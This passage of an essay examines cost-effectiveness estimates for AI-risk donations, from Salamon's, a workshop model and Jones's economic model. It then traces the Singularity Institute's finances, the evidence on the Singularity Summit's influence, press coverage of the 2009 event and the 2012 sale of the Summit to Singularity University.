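Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, took a middle position. He agreed that Kruel had dropped important context, and quoted Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much. He then quoted her next remark, that she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and "the bargain seems robust". She had allowed that a slower takeoff might make it about ten times worse. Muehlhauser wrote that he definitely disagreed and didn't think the estimate was "anywhere near that robust".

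He was right. Salamon had tested the result against a change in how fast AI improves, which is one of the less important inputs. Discussing it with many people doesn't help much either if they are all guessing at the same unknowns. The remark is also hard to reconcile with her own second rule.

Salamon replied that she agreed with him. The issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and she would not call any particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation could do about AI risk was "lower (though still high)", but she gave no new figure in that reply. One commenter went too far in complaining that she had made up the numbers to get a self-serving result and that their exact values therefore didn't matter. Because she wrote the inputs down, other people could find the weak ones.

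### A model based on persuasion

Participants at one of the community's rationality workshops made a similar estimate, which one of them published as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. In their model, a single researcher, drawn at random from the field, has the key insight that leads to AI, and humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously. They guessed a 10 percent risk from AI, that 100 good papers on safety would convert 30 percent of researchers, and that each paper would cost $100,000. Spending $10 million would then lower the risk by three percentage points, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar.

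The post converts this to "a little over two" expected lives per dollar, but 3 × 10⁻⁹ times 7 billion is 21. The post's figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten, and its model is more optimistic than Salamon's. The writer was suspicious of the result even at two lives, and looked for a missing factor that would reduce it at least a thousandfold, but didn't find one.

Yudkowsky identified a large part of the error in the estimate. He argued that researchers who worry about safety don't necessarily know how to build a safe AI, which might need completely different designs. Persuasion could usually at most make them quit, and then another researcher would destroy the world instead. He thought that persuading academics would therefore only delay the disaster a little. Another commenter noted that careless projects tend to be faster, so treating the winner as a random draw from all projects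 makes it look safer than it would be. The commenter added that similar assumptions would also make the institute's own plan to build a safe AI with a small team look better than it was. A third suggested that corrections of this kind might lower the estimate by a factor of 100 or more. A factor of 100 would leave about one life saved per $5, which is still extremely cheap.

One respondent stressed that the model was not the institute's. The respondent, who also made such estimates, did not expect convincing 30 percent of researchers to improve safety by anything close to 30 percent.

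### Jones's economic model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a society should spend in total, rather than how many lives a dollar saves, as Salamon did. He therefore needs a dollar value for a life, and uses the $10 million that US agencies use when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

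His model also has diminishing returns. A one-time extinction risk arrives after about ten years, and spending *x* lowers it to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Spending should rise until the next dollar reduces risk by less than a dollar's worth. Optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year in the baseline and averages above 8 percent when Jones varies the inputs at random. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases, and the exceptions mainly combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

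The baseline result in this March 2025 draft seems to be a mistake. If removing a 1 percent risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP, removing the half that can be removed is worth about 0.6 years, or 6 percent of GDP a year for a decade. Spending 15.8 percent would cost more than the benefit is worth. Jones appears to have measured spending in decades of GDP and the value of life in years of consumption.

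The cost per life supports the same conclusion. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which comes to $34 million per American life saved. The first dollars spent save lives for about $25 million each, still more than the $10 million Jones says a life is worth. The baseline inputs therefore justify no spending if only American lives are counted. A higher risk changes this result. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollars save American lives for about $5 million each, and a large program is worth its cost.

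Salamon and Jones differ most on how much spending reduces the risk. By Salamon's figures, $61 million of work lowers the chance of disaster by about a sixth, from 46 to 38 percent. By Jones's, spending a year of US GDP, around $29 trillion, lowers it by a quarter. Neither had data on this, so Jones tries values ranging from almost completely useless to almost completely effective.

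## What records and witnesses show about the conference's effect

Salamon closed the 2009 Summit by asking the audience, most of whom had paid to attend, for money. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers 2009), a report for Forbes, put attendance at more than 800 and the price of a weekend ticket at $498. If everyone had paid that price, the institute would have collected about $400,000, nearly two-thirds of its gross receipts for the year. Judging by the next year's accounts, it probably collected much less.

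Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, sent the figure of $631,794 for 2009 gross receipts to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, after he interviewed institute staff in February 2011. The staff told him that the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Thiel was a donor before the first Summit, so he was not recruited through the conference.

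From 2010 there are more exact figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the institute's tax filings.

| Year | Total revenue | Donations | Program services | Program services, share of revenue | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | 17.4% | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | 29.8% | $955,744 |
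| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | 18.1% | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | 0.1% | $702,093 |

"Program services" is the tax form's term for what a charity earns from its activities. An outsider who read the institute's filings up to 2009 concluded in *SIAI* (2011) that all of this income came from the Summit, which had been free until 2008. The program services figure is also a rough guide to the Summit's income in later years, but it could be too high if it includes money from the institute's rationality training, or too low if the institute recorded some ticket or sponsorship money as donations.

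The summary doesn't list the Summit's costs separately. According to *SIAI*, the 2007 conference cost $101,577, and income from registration and sponsors then kept pace with rising costs until the Summit made a surplus in 2010. If it roughly broke even every year after that, it accounted for about a quarter of the institute's spending in 2010, nearly 30 percent in 2011 and a little under a quarter in 2012.

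These figures describe the conference as a whole. People bought tickets before hearing any of the talks, and staff gave only a small share of them.

### Where the ticket money went

Tickets for the 2010 Summit cost $485 in June and $685 at the door. McCabe (2010) told buyers in *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* that a ticket was a tax-deductible donation, "almost all of which" supported the institute's research and academic work. Eight months later, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive".

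The two statements can't both be true of ticket sales as a whole. If 90 percent of the Summit's 2010 income had gone to research, the surplus would have been about $143,000, which is too large to call slight and would have paid Salamon's $36,000 salary for about four years. The Summit would also have made a large surplus if sponsors had covered the costs and left the ticket money for research.

The promotion makes more sense if it refers to one extra ticket. The institute had booked a ballroom with 1,100 seats, and once it had paid for the room, each extra attendee cost very little, so almost all of that person's money could go to research. But a buyer was unlikely to have read the sentence that way. The tax claim was also too simple, because US law lets people deduct only the part of a payment that exceeds the value of what they get for it.

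Many people at the 2010 Summit must have paid much less than the list price. The event's program income would cover only about 330 tickets at $485, yet *SIAI* reports that it was supposed to be the largest Summit so far. Students got $100 off, and anyone got another $100 off for each full-paying non-student they referred, so a student who made four such referrals could attend for free.

In the summer of 2011 the institute ran a drive in which major donors matched gifts up to $125,000, to pay for both research and the next Summit. A full match would bring in $250,000, slightly less than the institute's program income for that year. The Summit paid for itself, but an organizer has to pay for a hall and flights before most of the tickets are sold. In February the staff had told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though their needs could change. By August the institute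 had a new strategic plan, with the Summit as its fourth priority.

The drive paid for both research and the conference, so its total can't show which of them donors wanted. The filings don't show that the Summit brought in donations either. In 2011, donations fell by 12 percent, although program income rose by 78 percent.

### Tallinn, Karnofsky and Chalmers

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was already a donor to the institute when GiveWell spoke to him in May 2011. The institute's staff said he had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of the call and the emails that followed, he called the Summit valuable as a venue for discussing and spreading those ideas. He thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI.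 It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, though he didn't say that this happened at a Summit.

Tallinn, a friendly witness, also said that tools for making AI safer were clearly more valuable than awareness, the conference's main product. He added that the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work. His opinion still mattered a great deal to its budget, since MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists him among the donors who have given at least $500,000.

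Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the same call. He found the institute's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply at all to what happened. If he was right, spreading those concepts to a large audience was less valuable than Tallinn thought.

In June 2010, before that year's Summit, Karnofsky wrote in *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on GiveWell's blog, that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend the Summit and encouraged others who were interested to do the same. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether his position had changed, he answered that he still endorsed all three points.

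If he attended the Summit, it didn't persuade him to recommend the institute. He already thought AI was dangerous from reading blogs and talking to Vassar, so the Summit didn't convince him of that either. In the 2011 interview he said that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, for instance as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could judge, such as patents, publications or products. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as endorsers, but agreed that his view was fair for an outsider.

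A famous list of speakers is seriously limited in what it can do for a small charity, because a philosopher or a roboticist could accept an invitation without any opinion on Friendly AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky later led, became one of the institute's largest donors, but only years after the last Summit.

The best evidence that the conference affected research comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In the first footnote of *The Singularity* (2010), a nearly 60-page article in the Journal of Consciousness Studies, he says that an invitation to the 2009 Summit spurred him to think further about these issues. The article turns Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. It argues that, barring disasters or a decision to stop, human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI beyond any human within decades of that, and AI far beyond humans within decades more.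 Chalmers also wrote that academics had mostly ignored the topic and that he hoped to bring it to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

Chalmers, who had little reason to flatter the institute, names the Summit as one cause of his article, though he had been interested in the ideas since he was a student. The institute was advertising him as a speaker by July 2009, three months before Salamon spoke, so he was spurred by the invitation rather than by a staff talk. The talks may still have influenced the article afterwards. Chalmers thanks many people at the event for discussion, and Vassar and Carl Shulman, another institute researcher, for comments, but he doesn't mention Salamon.

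### Reactions to Salamon's opening talk

Reporters and bloggers wrote about Salamon's opening talk. The fullest account was Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), which accurately described her central argument about competition for resources and reported her view that AI called for even more care than nuclear weapons do.

The article then combined her talk with the next one, in which Anders Sandberg discussed copying a particular human brain. The writer concluded that, since test subjects tend to be students, the first AI would probably have the personality of a "half stoned, cash-strapped, college student", and that humanity might survive by letting it win at beer pong. Readers would have learned what Salamon was worried about, but found little reason to think the writer shared the worry.

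In *Singularity Summit 2009*, a blog post for Discover, Khan (2009) found the talk "not too surprising", because he had spoken to Salamon before and knew the institute's work. He thought she hurried at the end, where she said what research was needed, so the audience perhaps missed some points. He praised her closing talk more enthusiastically ("Preach it girl!"). But he went to the Summit mostly to socialize, and expected to take away more from the people he met at bars afterwards than from the talks.

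A blogger for The New Atlantis called the opening talk a "fairly standard" speech about promise and peril and said neither of the first two talks was of particular note. He was having trouble setting up at the time and did not blog either talk live, so his account is weak evidence for judging them. He conceded that whether we might all kill ourselves is an important question.

None of the three said the talk had changed his mind. They are also a poor sample of 800 people, since two were there to write about the event and the third already knew the speaker. Myers didn't mention Salamon. She wrote that the crowd's favorite was Brad Templeton's talk on the future of cars, which included videos of robotic vehicles, and that Kurzweil got wild applause. She defined the Singularity as machine intelligence melding with ours, which is Kurzweil's definition, not the institute's. She also quoted a Berkeley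 doctoral student in computer science who had not attended and who said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity.

The institute's supporters worried about this mix-up. One complained in an online discussion that academics often couldn't distinguish the institute from Kurzweil's projects, such as Singularity University, a teaching organization he had co-founded that charged $25,000 for a two-month course. The academics heard about Kurzweil, the Summit and the institute together, and assumed that the institute was responsible for all of it. Another supporter was embarrassed to mention the institute's full name. These are anecdotes, but they fit the press coverage. Kurzweil's fame probably drew people to the Summit, but it also made it harder for the audience to notice that the institute's staff were arguing for something else.

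### The sale to Singularity University

The last Summit took place at the Masonic Center in San Francisco on 13–14 October 2012. Two-day tickets cost $635 in early August, before a planned price rise, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). More than 600 people came, fewer than in 2009. In the November newsletter, MIRI listed coverage by the BBC, the Wall Street Journal and The Verge, and Muehlhauser reported that many people had told him, unprompted, that it was the best Summit yet. This is weak evidence of anything beyond their own enjoyment, since people who approach a conference's host tend to be those who enjoyed it. He also wrote that the Summit was "a tremendous amount of work each year" and had left him with several weeks of sleep debt.

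The institute's summer 2012 fundraising drive brought in $300,000, including matching money. That was about as much as its program income for the whole year, and the Summit's share of that income had to cover the Summit's own costs.

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the conference, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute would find a new name and continue to co-produce the Summit in some later years. Neither side published a price. ProPublica's summary shows $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after nothing in 2010 and 2011. The Summit may account for much of this, but the summary doesn't list what the institute sold, and the same line shows a loss in 2014, so it must cover other assets too.

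Muehlhauser said the institute made the sale because the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and because the money would help it hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) added that 12 years of movement-building had produced enough supporters and potential researchers, which he summed up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The institute's new name would also reduce confusion with the buyer, whose chancellor was Kurzweil.

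These reasons are plausible, but according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), it was Singularity University that approached the institute, in late 2011. The deal took a year to close. The newsletter called the sale the nonprofit equivalent of a "successful exit" and gave Vassar most of the credit. It also credited him with nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011 and with building ties to Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. But it suggested that his most important contribution was helping to start local communities in New York and the Bay Area, which supplied staff and donors. Those communities grew during the same years as the Summit, so it is very hard to say how much of the institute's growth was due to the conference.

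In 2013, the year after it sold the Summit, the institute's donations rose by 32 percent, to $1.33 million. Its spending fell by almost half, partly because the rationality training had moved to a separate organization. So the institute could raise money without a conference, at least for a while. This is a crude test of the Summit's effect, because some donors may have first heard of the institute there, and tax filings don't record how donors found a charity.
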